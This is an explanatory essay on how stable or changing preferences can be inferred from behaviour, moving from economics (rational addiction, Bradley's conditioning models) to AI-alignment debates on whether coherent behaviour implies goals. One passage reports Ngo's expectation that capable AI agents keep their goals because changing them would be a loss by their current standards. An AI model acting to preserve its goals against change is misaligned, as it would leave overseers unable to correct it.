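Stigler and Becker suggest that a lasting taste for social distinction explains even fashion, which looks like the hardest case for stable tastes because people who admired shoulder pads one year dislike them a few years later. People gain distinction by being early to adopt what others will soon approve. When other people gain distinction, yours falls, so you have to buy new clothes to keep your place. This account predicts that fashion will be strongest in goods that other people see and that wear out fairly quickly. There is more fashion in furniture than in housing, and none in car pistons. Fickle tastes wouldn't explain that pattern, so the case for stable tastes seems stronger for fashion than for heroin.

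They carry the thesis further than most economists would. If tastes are stable, they say, people should not discount the future at all, because discounting implies that a person's taste for consumption in 1984 grows as 1984 approaches. They knew of no important behaviour that the idea of discounting had helped to explain. Most experiments on choices that reverse as a date approaches came later. New information can explain many of those reversals, but hardly anyone now thinks people give next year the same weight as today.

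### Rational addiction

Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the account of heroin into a fuller theory in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, as in Crawford's later test for habits, a smoker's past smoking affects her present utility. Each cigarette adds to a stock that gradually wears off. This stock harms her but also makes the next cigarette more satisfying. If the second effect is strong enough, past smoking raises her present demand even though her utility function never changes.

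We can see how this works with two periods. Let c₁ and c₂ be the amounts she smokes, and measure utility in pounds. Smoking gives her 10c₁ − c₁²/2 in period 1 and

10c₂ − c₂²/2 + 0.5c₁c₂ − 6c₁

in period 2. The term 0.5c₁c₂ represents the craving that her earlier smoking created, and 6c₁ represents the harm it did. Cigarettes cost £4 in period 1. In period 2 they cost either £4 again or, if the government announces a tax in advance, £7.

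| Smoker | Price in period 2 | Smokes in period 1 | Smokes in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | £4 | 4 | 8 |
| Plans ahead | £7 | 2 | 4 |
| Ignores the future | £4 | 6 | 9 |
| Ignores the future | £7 | 6 | 6 |

At a constant price of £4, the smoker who plans ahead raises her consumption from 4 in period 1 to 8 in period 2. If she had not smoked in period 1, she would have chosen 6 in period 2. When she hears about the tax, she cuts down immediately, although today's price hasn't changed, because she will smoke less in period 2 and so has less reason to build up a craving. A smoker who ignores the future smokes 6 in period 1 whether or not she hears about the tax.

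The theory's distinctive prediction is therefore that people will smoke less today if they expect cigarettes to cost more later. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found this pattern in American state data in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994), although their estimates also implied that smokers were implausibly impatient. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi found better evidence in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), which showed that smokers responded to tax increases that states had passed but not yet brought into effect.

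Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst cast doubt on the usual statistical test for rational addiction in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004). When they applied it to Canadian data, milk, eggs and oranges appeared rationally addictive too. The test tends to give a positive result for any product whose sales change slowly from year to year, so many of the studies that seemed to confirm the theory are weak evidence for it. The study of announced taxes doesn't depend on that test.

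Even good evidence of foresight would not show that smokers have stable preferences, because the smokers in Gruber and Köszegi's model also respond to future prices, even though they have present bias and know it. We could also describe a smoker, like Jacobs's ice-cream buyer, as having either one lasting taste or a changing one, which in her case changes in a regular way as she smokes. The choice between these descriptions matters only when we ask how she judges her own future. Becker and Murphy assume that she counts the satisfaction of a future craving as a benefit, just as she will when she has the craving, but a smoker who thought of the craving as an intrusion would not count it that way.

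### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Richard Bradley (2009) asks how much preference change can be explained with fixed tastes. He compares three models, each of which lets more of the agent's mind change than the last. In classical conditioning, only her information changes. In Jeffrey conditioning, her prior beliefs can change too. In generalised conditioning, her fundamental desires can change as well.

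*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) gives the mathematics. Let p(X) be the agent's degree of belief in X, and let v(X) be the desirability of X, meaning how much she would welcome the news that X is true. The desirability of X is the average desirability of the ways X could be true, weighted by how likely each is if X is true. We set the desirability of anything she is already certain of to zero, because it is no news to her. Let q and w be her degrees of belief and desirabilities after the change.

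**Classical conditioning.** If she learns that A is true, and nothing else, then

q(X) = p(X | A) and w(X) = v(X and A) − v(A).

When she learns that A is true, the attitudes she already had on that supposition become her actual attitudes. One of Bradley's examples is a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the host is serving fish and red if he is serving meat. When she phones and learns that it is fish, she chooses white. Her conditional preferences about wine are the same as before, and she has only learned which supposition is correct.

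Under this model, the commuter's choice after the news must match what she would have chosen beforehand on the supposition that the news was true. If she had said she would take the train even in a strike, and then took the bus when the strike came, learning of the strike could not explain her choice.

**Jeffrey conditioning.** People often change their beliefs without becoming certain of anything. Suppose the train is always on time unless there is a strike, and has a 0.4 chance in a strike. If the commuter thinks the chance of a strike is 1/6, the train's chance is 5/6 + (1/6 × 0.4) = 0.9, as before. Now she hears a muffled announcement and raises the chance of a strike to 0.6. To find her new beliefs, we divide the possibilities into cases A₁, A₂ and so on that don't overlap, and use

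q(X) = the sum over i of p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ).

With the two cases "strike" and "no strike", the train's chance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, so she takes the bus. She would switch at any strike probability above one half. Her new desirabilities are

w(X) = the sum over i of v(X and Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ | X), minus a constant.

The constant is the same for every X, so it doesn't affect her ranking. The weights on the cases have changed, but the value of each combination of X and a case has changed only by the constant.

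Both models assume rigidity, meaning that what the agent believes and wants, supposing a given case is true, stays the same when the cases become more or less likely. Bradley points out that the way someone learns a fact can break this assumption. Someone who learns the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, or learns that there is a snake in the house by standing on it, may form new attitudes that the fact itself does not support.

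**Generalised conditioning.** Here the desirability of each case can also change:

w(X) = the sum over i of [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X).

If her beliefs stay the same, this reduces to a formula for a pure change of taste, as Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, shows:

w(X) = v(X) + the sum over i of [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X).

Suppose the bus runs along a river, the train doesn't, and the commuter comes to love the view. If the view now adds 0.3 to the value of a journey, the bus is worth 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 to her and the train is still worth 0.9. (Both figures omit the same constant.) She takes the bus, as she did during the strike, although the train's chance is still 0.9.

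This last model can describe everything the others can't, but it rules out nothing unless we choose the cases before we look at the change. Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's result that any change in an agent's beliefs and desires fits generalised conditioning for some way of dividing up the cases. When there are finitely many possibilities, this is because we can make each complete possibility its own case and give it whatever new probability and desirability we need. We can avoid any intransitive preference in a similar way, by splitting options finely enough. If we choose "view" and "no view" in advance, the model does rule out some changes, because the commuter's new taste must then raise the value of every route along the river by the same amount.

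Grüne-Yanoff also objects that the model has no rule for how one change of preference should affect others. Suppose a diner prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one, and then comes to prefer the Chinese one to the Afghan one. She could adopt any of three consistent rankings.

| New ranking, best first | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
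| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Grüne-Yanoff thinks the diner should change her ranking no more than she has to, which rules out the last ranking unless she has another reason for it. This is sensible advice for the diner, but an observer inferring her goals should be careful with it. If she had ranked the restaurants by how spicy their food was and then stopped liking spicy food, that one change of taste would reverse her preference in all three pairs.

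### When tastes themselves seem to change

Most people would say that their tastes, and not only their information, have changed since childhood. Yet economists have paid so little attention to preference change that Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change*, calls it a "blind spot".

Heroin is an awkward example for the thesis of stable tastes, because it acts directly on the brain. If preferences are mental states, they depend on the brain, and we should expect a drug that disrupts the brain to alter some of them. We should expect the same of brain injuries and of ordinary events such as growing up. Stigler and Becker show that a person with fixed tastes could take rising doses, but they give no reason to think that the drug leaves tastes unchanged. They could adopt the behavioural reading of preference, but would then give up any claim about what the addict wants.

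Information can also change what someone wants without giving her a reason to change. Suppose an outgoing woman learns that a close friend has died, and for months afterwards she has no wish for company. The news caused the change, but it wasn't evidence that parties were less fun than she had thought, as news of a strike is evidence to the commuter that the train is less reliable. If she liked company for its own sake, she has lost a terminal preference, even though she lost it by learning a fact.

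Someone who believes in stable tastes could say that she always wanted cheerfulness, and that grief has made company less able to cheer her up. This is possible, but it should also predict other behaviour, such as gladly accepting some other way of cheering up. If she doesn't want to be cheered up either, we would have to find another lasting goal behind cheerfulness.

In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List (2011) describe people who stop caring about features of their options that used to matter to them. For example, someone may stop caring about anything to do with poverty and become very interested in luxury, while still remembering everything she knew about poverty. In their model, each option has many features, but only some of them motivate the agent at a given time, and her preferences change when a different set of features motivates her. This explanation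 can limit which preferences she could have. If her ranking of the options is fixed for each set of motivating features, three features allow at most eight rankings, because each feature either matters to her or doesn't.

Dietrich and List accept that one could redescribe every such change as new information, by dividing the options finely enough and giving the agent beliefs about all the extra differences. They object that, although this keeps the theory's simple assumption of fixed tastes, it requires the agent to have beliefs and preferences about a huge number of finely described options, and it isn't plausible that people have them.

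The face experiments, in which people came to favour a photograph they had originally rejected, are also hard to explain by new information. People had seen both faces from the start, and the only new information was a false indication of which one they had picked. That was not evidence about how either face looked, though it could have changed their preference if they treated their supposed choice as a sign of what they liked.

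Stigler and Becker answer all such cases by objecting, as Becker had already done with Michael, that a change of taste can explain anything. They call such changes "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has got stuck, and prefer to explain behaviour by prices and incomes, whose effects follow known laws. Bradley replies that the changes in belief one would have to assume to keep tastes fixed "may well be as ad hoc" as the changes in taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence.

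Bradley's reply seems right, but it doesn't make the two kinds of explanation equally good in every case. The desire for distinction explains which goods go in and out of style in fashion, while changing taste alone does not. For the woman who received the letter, a change in what she wants follows an event we can observe, but we would have to invent the lasting goal behind it.

### Did the goal change, or only the means?

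Suppose two commuters, Ann and Beth, both switch from the train to the bus during a strike. At first, both want only to arrive by nine, and this is still all Ann wants when the strike is over. Beth comes to love the view of the river, which adds 0.3 to the value of a bus journey. Their choices during the strike are identical, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

**Restoring the old information.** When the strike ends and the train's chance is 0.9 again, Ann should go back to the train and Beth should stay on the bus. This test is easy to run, and sometimes we only have to wait for the old circumstances to return.

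But it is difficult to restore someone's old situation completely. Ann may have found a short cut from the bus stop that raises her chance of being on time to 0.95, in which case she will stay on the bus although her goal is the same. She has also learned that strikes happen. Bradley shows that someone can undo generalised conditioning by going back to her earlier attitudes to each case, unless she has ruled any of them out with certainty, in which case further conditioning can't restore her old beliefs.

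Experience is even harder to undo. Beth may always have liked river views but not known that the bus had one. Information would then have caused her switch, as it did Ann's, yet she would stay on the bus after the strike. To rule this out, we would want to know that she had already ridden the bus for months without looking up from her phone.

The test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the letter about the friend's death was a mistake, and the friend is alive. The woman would probably want company again as soon as she learned this. By this test, her liking for company would look like a means that had adjusted to the facts, even though she may have lost a terminal preference and regained it.

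Someone who wants a thing only as a means should want it less once she can get the end another way. If the office lets everyone start whenever they like, Ann can't be late, so she should stop caring which route she takes. Beth will still prefer the bus. Someone who wants firewood only for warmth should lose interest in it when her house gets central heating, and someone who buys new clothes only for distinction should buy fewer if she can get as much distinction from a prestigious job.

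To run this test, we have to guess what the end is. If Ann still prefers the bus after the rule changes, she may have come to like the bus for itself, or she may want to arrive by nine for a reason we didn't think of, such as meeting a colleague. A person who drinks coffee both to stay awake and for its taste will keep drinking it after a good night's sleep, so the fact that she keeps drinking it doesn't show that staying awake was never a goal. Passing the test shows only that Ann wanted the train as a means to punctuality. Punctuality is probably itself a means to keeping her job, and that goal could have changed without affecting how she travels.

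A substitute can also temporarily remove a terminal desire. A child who wants to play football for its own sake may lose interest after an afternoon of tennis because he is tired. If we assumed that tennis had given him what he wanted from football, we would wrongly conclude that he had only wanted exercise.

**Seeing whether she would protect or undo the change.** Someone with a fixed goal should usually welcome information that changes her choice of means. Before any news, Ann takes the train and has a 0.9 chance of arriving on time. If she could find out each morning whether there was a strike, she would take the bus on strike days and the train on the rest, and her chance would be

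(5/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 0.7) = 0.95.

So she should be willing to pay something for the news. Beth's case is different. Suppose that, while she still cares only about punctuality, she foresees that riding the bus would make her love the view. Loving the view would lead her to take the bus even on normal days, which would lower her chance of arriving on time from 0.9 to 0.7. That is a loss by her current goal, so she should be willing to pay to avoid it. Once she loves the view, she should also be unwilling to lose that love, because she would then give up journeys she values at 1.0 for ones she values at 0.9.

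This is the most direct of the three tests, because she judges the change by what she wanted before it. However, we have to ask her before and after, and she must be able to foresee the change. People also sometimes want new tastes. Someone who signs up for a course in classical music may hope to start loving the music, and she would pay for that change even though it affects what she enjoys for its own sake. Stigler and Becker would say she is investing in her ability to appreciate music and her tastes will stay the same. Her willingness to pay for the course fits both descriptions.

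Wanting to undo a change is just as ambiguous. Stigler and Becker point out that a heroin user would be better off if a new treatment reduced the drug's harmful effect on later euphoria. An addict with stable tastes would therefore pay to have her old responsiveness back, and so would an addict who thought the drug had given her a desire she didn't want. We might tell the two apart by offering a treatment that removed the desire for euphoria altogether. The addict with stable tastes should refuse it if she judges it only by how much euphoria she would get. But if she also wants to keep her job and her money, she may accept it as a means to those ends, so accepting it would not show that her goals had changed.

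## What inconsistent behaviour shows about goals

The tests for telling Ann from Beth are meant to identify each commuter's goal, on the assumption that she has one. An observer could doubt that assumption. An agent might choose with perfect consistency while wanting nothing, or inconsistently despite having one lasting goal.

### Does consistency imply a goal?

Much of the debate about what inconsistent behaviour shows comes from people trying to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts from the money pump. The traveller with circular preferences would stop wasting taxi fares if she adopted any consistent ranking of the cities, but the argument doesn't determine which city she should rank first. Yudkowsky also argues that a very capable agent will have eliminated any waste that people could predict, so it should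 look consistent to us. Writers who use the argument usually add that such an agent will pursue goals.

An agent's preferences among lotteries are "consistent" here, or "coherent" as writers on AI call them, if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, and the independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries. Continuity requires that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy these axioms.

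Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function, because we can always choose a function over whole histories that gives 1 to each act the agent would take. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore seems to rule out no behaviour. Shah explains that most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries. If every act has a known result, only transitivity still matters, and we can satisfy it by ranking the history the agent chose above the others. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound, but holds that Shah misses a connection between the axioms and goals.

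Shah argues against the claim that intelligence alone implies goals. People may still be likely to build systems that have goals, but he treats that as a separate question.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo largely agrees with Shah and attributes the problem to applying the axioms to choices made over time. The axioms apply to preferences at a single moment among outcomes, only one of which will ever happen. To apply them to a series of choices, we have to define the outcomes. If they are whole histories, no series of choices is inconsistent. If they are momentary states of the world, the traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a round trip looks inconsistent, but this definition also excludes some sensible goals.

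One of Ngo's examples is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No single year's state of the world need contain a record of whether she has succeeded. Two years are enough to see the problem. Suppose that success is worth 1 and anything else 0, and we try to build these values by adding a number for the state in each year. Let r₁ and r₂ be the numbers for years with a reader, and n₁ and n₂ those for years without. Then

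r₁ + r₂ = 1, while r₁ + n₂ = 0, n₁ + r₂ = 0 and n₁ + n₂ = 0.

Adding the first and last equations gives a total of 1 for all four numbers, but adding the middle two gives a total of 0. No numbers can satisfy all four equations, even though the goal itself is not strange.

Defining preferences over momentary states doesn't prevent us from redescribing inconsistent behaviour as consistent either. The traveller comes home older and with memories of the trip, so she is never in the same state again. We normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we call her inconsistent, though the second time she gets both an ice cream and a memory of having refused one. But she can care enormously about that memory without violating any axiom. No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, either. Ngo still expects very capable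 agents to keep theirs, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it would lose, by its present standards, if it came to want something else.

He concludes that consistency rules something out only if we classify outcomes by features that people consider important, and that we should instead ask whether behaviour looks goal-directed and admit that this is a matter of judgement. (He later added that he was no longer sure his two definitions of an outcome were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.)

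It seems premature to give up on consistency, since an observer can choose the classification before looking at the choices. Even then, passing the test does not show that an agent has a goal. An agent that always takes whichever option is labelled "A" will pass the strictest test on ten choices, which only 2 of the 1,024 possible records pass. If we swap the labels, it will take the other option. An agent that wants apples would keep taking the apple under its new label, just as the commuter who wants to be punctual takes the bus when the trains stop. Choices that keep leading to the same result when the means change are much better evidence of a goal than choices that merely never conflict.

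In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley challenges an earlier step of the argument. Writers on AI often cite theorems that supposedly prove an agent must maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect she cares about and better in none. Thornley finds no theorem that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not her preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

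Money pumps connect inconsistency with losses only under further assumptions. This is partly a dispute about the word "theorem", since an argument can be good without being a theorem. More seriously, Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book offers a money pump for each of the four axioms, but it assumes completeness when arguing for the other three. If agents can safely have incomplete preferences, those three arguments fail too.

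### Pressure towards consistency

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses what matters. An agent whose behaviour can be rationalised isn't necessarily consistent, because consistency also depends on what the agent wants and believes. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but we should expect the second couple to settle their quarrel eventually and drive off.

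A single agent can be in conflict in the same way. Grace's example is an assistant that offers $5 a week for its owner's gym membership, pays $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the mornings. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals, or it may want its owner to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weigh these differently in each comparison. In that second case, it is wasting money by its own preferences, so it has a reason to change. Its designers have the same reason to change it, and less wasteful rivals may replace it.

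Grace suspects that agents that reform this way usually end up with preferences close to the ones they started with. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. It would then pursue mostly the same things with less waste, which would make it look more goal-directed.

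An agent whose preferences depend on the date may not be under this pressure. If it consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, Grace sees no obvious conflict within it. Its owner might see a conflict, though. If he refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys him one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them could have done better overall.

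How strong the pressure is remains an open question. Grace points out that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the argument may not apply to something that has no preferences, only a tendency to behave in certain ways. She also doubts that an inconsistent agent must want to become consistent. Suppose someone values an apple at exactly £1 in one comparison and exactly £2 in another. To them, £1 is as good as an apple and an apple is as good as £2, so they could say that losing a pound leaves them no worse off. We can say they wasted the pound only if we give their preference for more money priority over the comparisons that conflict with it.

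Grace's argument gives more reason to expect that capable agents will have goals, but it assumes that they already have something like preferences, so it can't show that a consistent agent has preferences at all.

### Several goals, or no ranking

An agent who chooses inconsistently may have several goals and act on different ones at different times, rather than having no goal or having changed it. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler count the rankings needed to explain a set of choices, and each ranking could stand for one of these goals.

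Suppose a woman chooses lunch from salad, pasta and a burger. She ranks them in that order for health and in the reverse order for pleasure. If she acts on one goal or the other each day, she will never choose pasta while all three are available, because it comes second in both rankings. Over ten such lunches there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of choices, and she could produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, or less than 2 per cent. If we also know that she puts health first on weekdays and pleasure first at weekends, only one sequence is possible.

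If she often picks the pasta, she may be weighing the goals against each other. If salad, pasta and burger score 10, 6 and 0 for health and 0, 6 and 10 for pleasure, pasta has the highest total, with 12 against 10 for each of the others. These predictions depend on having evidence for the two rankings before we see her lunches. Otherwise, we could add a third ranking with pasta at the top, and any choice would fit.

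An agent may also reverse a choice because she has no preference between the options. In an example from Thornley, someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer one to the other. If she were indifferent, offering an extra dollar with the egg would make her choose it. But the dollar may not settle her choice, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

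Gaps in an agent's preferences can make her choices look circular. If she prefers an egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between either of these and an album, she might pick the album over the egg with a dollar, then the egg alone over the album. Treating both choices as preferences would make her preferences seem to form a cycle.

If the tea drinker pays ten cents extra for tea on Monday and ten cents extra for coffee on Friday, she isn't indifferent between them, but she could have a preferential gap that ten cents is too little to close. Then neither choice reveals a preference, and she has none to change. We can test for a gap by raising the price difference. If she has one, she should choose the cheaper drink every time once the difference is large enough. If she strongly prefers tea on Monday and coffee on Friday, she will keep paying extra for each.

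Someone with gaps seems open to a money pump. She could turn down the egg with a dollar, then choose the plain egg over the album, ending up a dollar worse off than if she had accepted the first offer. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, she takes the album after refusing the egg with a dollar. That doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

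The policy will not force her to take something she likes less if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what options are coming. Suppose it rules out the egg because the egg is worse than an option she turned down, and she prefers the egg to the album. By transitivity, the album is also worse than that option. Everything left would then be worse than what she gave up, so she would not have given it up.

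The proof assumes that she can foresee which options she will have. Suppose she chooses the album over the egg plus a dollar, but a fire destroys the album and she can now have only the plain egg or nothing. Both are worse than what she refused, so the policy rules out both and needs an exception for surprises. Still, an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid foreseeable losses without maximizing any utility function over eggs and albums, and her choice between the two may reverse depending on what she refused earlier.

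### Separating goals from mistakes

A person can also behave inconsistently because she pursues one goal badly. A chess player who gives away her queen by mistake still wants to win. We usually allow for mistakes when we work out what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we can't determine from behaviour alone how much to allow for them.

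This model divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what she wants by assigning a number from −1 to 1 to each act in each situation. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function are compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π.

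Every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, because we can choose a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so more observation won't help.

Suppose Ann's policy is to take the train on normal days and the bus during strikes. We could explain it in any of these ways:

| Planner | Reward | What Ann is like |
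|---|---|---|
| Picks the act with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Ignores rewards and follows her routine | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the act with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |

None of these is how we would describe Ann, who wants to be punctual and is fairly good at it. But that description has a mirror image too. For any planner p, define an opposite planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

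−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Ann's policy therefore also fits someone who wants to be late and is so bad at it that she arrives on time.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument then goes as follows:

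1. Take the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward, whatever it is.
2. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy π, which takes only a little extra code.
3. Given π, a few more lines will produce any of the three pairs in the table. For example, a program can give 1 to an act if π would choose it and 0 otherwise.
4. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.
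5. Reversing the signs of a planner and reward also takes little code, so a sensible pair and its mirror image are about equally simple.

The sensible pair is probably much longer than the ones in the table. To separate a person's wants from her mistakes, it has to include how her biases vary across every situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. We don't need that information to reproduce her behaviour. If each extra bit of code halves the weight we give an explanation, one that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one.

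This last part is a conjecture, and the rest depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest code, but they would already have to know what people want. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but we could get around this by using one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

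The tests that separate Ann from Beth have the same problem, because what Ann would pay for news of a strike and what she would say if we asked her are also part of her policy. Her payments and answers are good evidence about her goals only if we assume that people usually pay for what they want and say what they mean.

Looking inside an agent can help identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that his hand is even better. These goals are opposites in this situation, but either would explain her choice. If we could read the procedure she follows, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet when that chance is above a half, or that she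 estimates it from Bob's manner and matches the bet when it is below a half. Either finding would tell us her goal if we knew which part of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob. Working that out in a brain is a difficult problem of its own.

The same ambiguity arises when we ask whether a goal has changed. Suppose a drug or a manipulative advertisement makes someone act differently. She may have a new reward and pursue it competently, or she may have kept the old reward and be acting against it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest calling her preferences overridden if her new behaviour scores badly by her reward function. This definition is reasonable, but to use it we must already have decided that her reward stayed the same.

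### What an assumption about error buys

Armstrong and Mindermann think we can make progress with what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about likely rewards or planners that we can't learn from behaviour alone. A common one is that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed that this assumption goes wrong when the mistakes are systematic. They instead allow for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and present bias, and infer the biases and preferences together.

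A made-up example shows why that helps. A chocolate bar gives a woman 6 units of pleasure and an apple gives her 3, but the chocolate will harm her health later. We don't know whether that harm is as bad to her as losing 2 units of pleasure or 4. When one option seems better to her by d units, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If she has present bias with β = 0.5, she gives the harm half weight when the chocolate is in front of her, and gives both the pleasure and the harm half weight when she orders in advance.

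| What she is like | Chance of chocolate on the day | Chance of ordering an apple in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Minds the harm by 2, no bias | 73% | 27% |
| Minds the harm by 4, no bias | 27% | 73% |
| Minds the harm by 4, present bias | 73% | 62% |

Suppose she picks chocolate all ten times it is in front of her, and an apple all five times she orders in advance. An observer who considers only the first two rows will favour the first by about 148 to 1 and conclude that she hardly minds the harm. More days of the same kind would make him more certain. An observer who compares the first row with the third will find that the ten chocolate choices fit both equally well, while the five apple choices favour the third by about 66 to 1. He will conclude that she minds the harm a lot and has trouble acting on it.

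His conclusion still depends on which errors he allows for. Suppose instead that the harm matters to her by only 2 units and she judges it correctly on the day, but in advance she gives everything half weight and counts the harm double. The chances are again 73 and 62 per cent, so no amount of data of this kind could separate the two explanations. To prefer the present-bias explanation, we have to assume that she judges her interests better in advance. That is plausible for chocolate, but less so for someone who plans a punishing exercise routine every Sunday and sensibly drops it on Monday.

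People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, but they also cite evidence that people don't share all of them. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on a well-known puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

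### Preferences about one's own preferences

One way to choose between these assumptions is to let the agent decide which of her preferences count, as Armstrong has suggested for desires that come and go. Suppose someone wants a certain amount of company in an average week. She accepts some invitations and refuses others, so her choices keep reversing.

Suppose someone accepts some invitations and refuses others. We could treat the inconsistency as an error, decide whether she wants company, and ignore the choices that don't fit. We could also take the desire at face value, as a preference for, say, between six and ten hours of company in the past seven days. She should then accept invitations after a quiet week and refuse them after a busy one. Or she could want company only as a means to something deeper, such as feeling connected to people. She should then be happy to replace it with television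 or a drug that gave her the same feeling.

Each of these readings suits some desires but gives bad results if we apply it to all of them. If we treat every fluctuation as an error, she may have no preferences left. If we take every fluctuation at face value, we count each passing mood as something she truly wants. If we look for something deeper behind every desire, we may decide that she wants only a few simple feelings and would gladly give up all her friends for them.

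Armstrong argues that consistency can't settle which reading is right, because adding a date or some other variable can make any of these desires consistent. He would ask what the person wants her preferences to be. Her favourite film, for example, may depend on her mood. She may not want to get rid of her moods, though she would like to control them better and never have the worst ones. What she wants then includes her changing taste in films but not her worst moods.

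In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, Ferreira makes a similar proposal within economics. He objects to models that treat every departure from a stable ranking as a mistake. He calls a preference reflexive if the person identifies with it, which roughly means that she judges it favourably or wants to act on it. Someone who eats chocolate while wishing she didn't want it has made a mistake by her own standards, but someone who becomes a vegetarian and is glad of it has changed her choices without making one. Ferreira applies the distinction to people who alternate between several goals and to people whose single preference evolves. He would use it to refine economists' judgements about what makes people better off.

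Armstrong wants to identify a person's true preferences, whereas Ferreira's proposal allows the person to remain inconsistent, as long as they approve of the preferences behind their choices.

One objection is that preferences about preferences can be inconsistent too. If we ask the woman with the chocolate which ranking she would rather have, her answer when she orders in advance may differ from her answer when the chocolate is in front of her.

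| Her answer in advance | Her answer on the day | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Apple first | Apple first | Eating the chocolate is a mistake by her standards at both times |
| Whichever suits her mood | Whichever suits her mood | Both choices express preferences she accepts |
| Apple first | Chocolate first | Her preferences about preferences reverse as well |

In the last case, we could ask which of her two answers she would rather give. But her answer to that question may also change each time, and we could go on asking for ever. If we stop at the second question, we need a reason to trust her answer to it more than her answers to the first, because a preference doesn't gain authority just by being about another preference.

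A defender can reply that the series only has to reach a level at which her answers stop changing. A smoker who wants to quit both before and after every cigarette gives us good reason to treat her smoking as a lapse. This reply works for many ordinary cases, but it assumes that her answers are steadier than her choices, which we have to check. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which changing the order of the questions altered how people assessed their own values. In the choice-blindness experiments, people sincerely defended faces they had rejected, so someone may endorse a preference only because she believes she acted on it.

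We also infer what a person endorses from her words and actions, which fit many combinations of wants and mistakes. To narrow these down, we have to assume that she is more likely to fail to act on her preferences than to be wrong about what they are. That seems right for a smoker who says she wants to quit. But if someone has persuaded herself that she ought to enjoy opera, how she spends her free evenings may be a better guide to her preferences than what she says.
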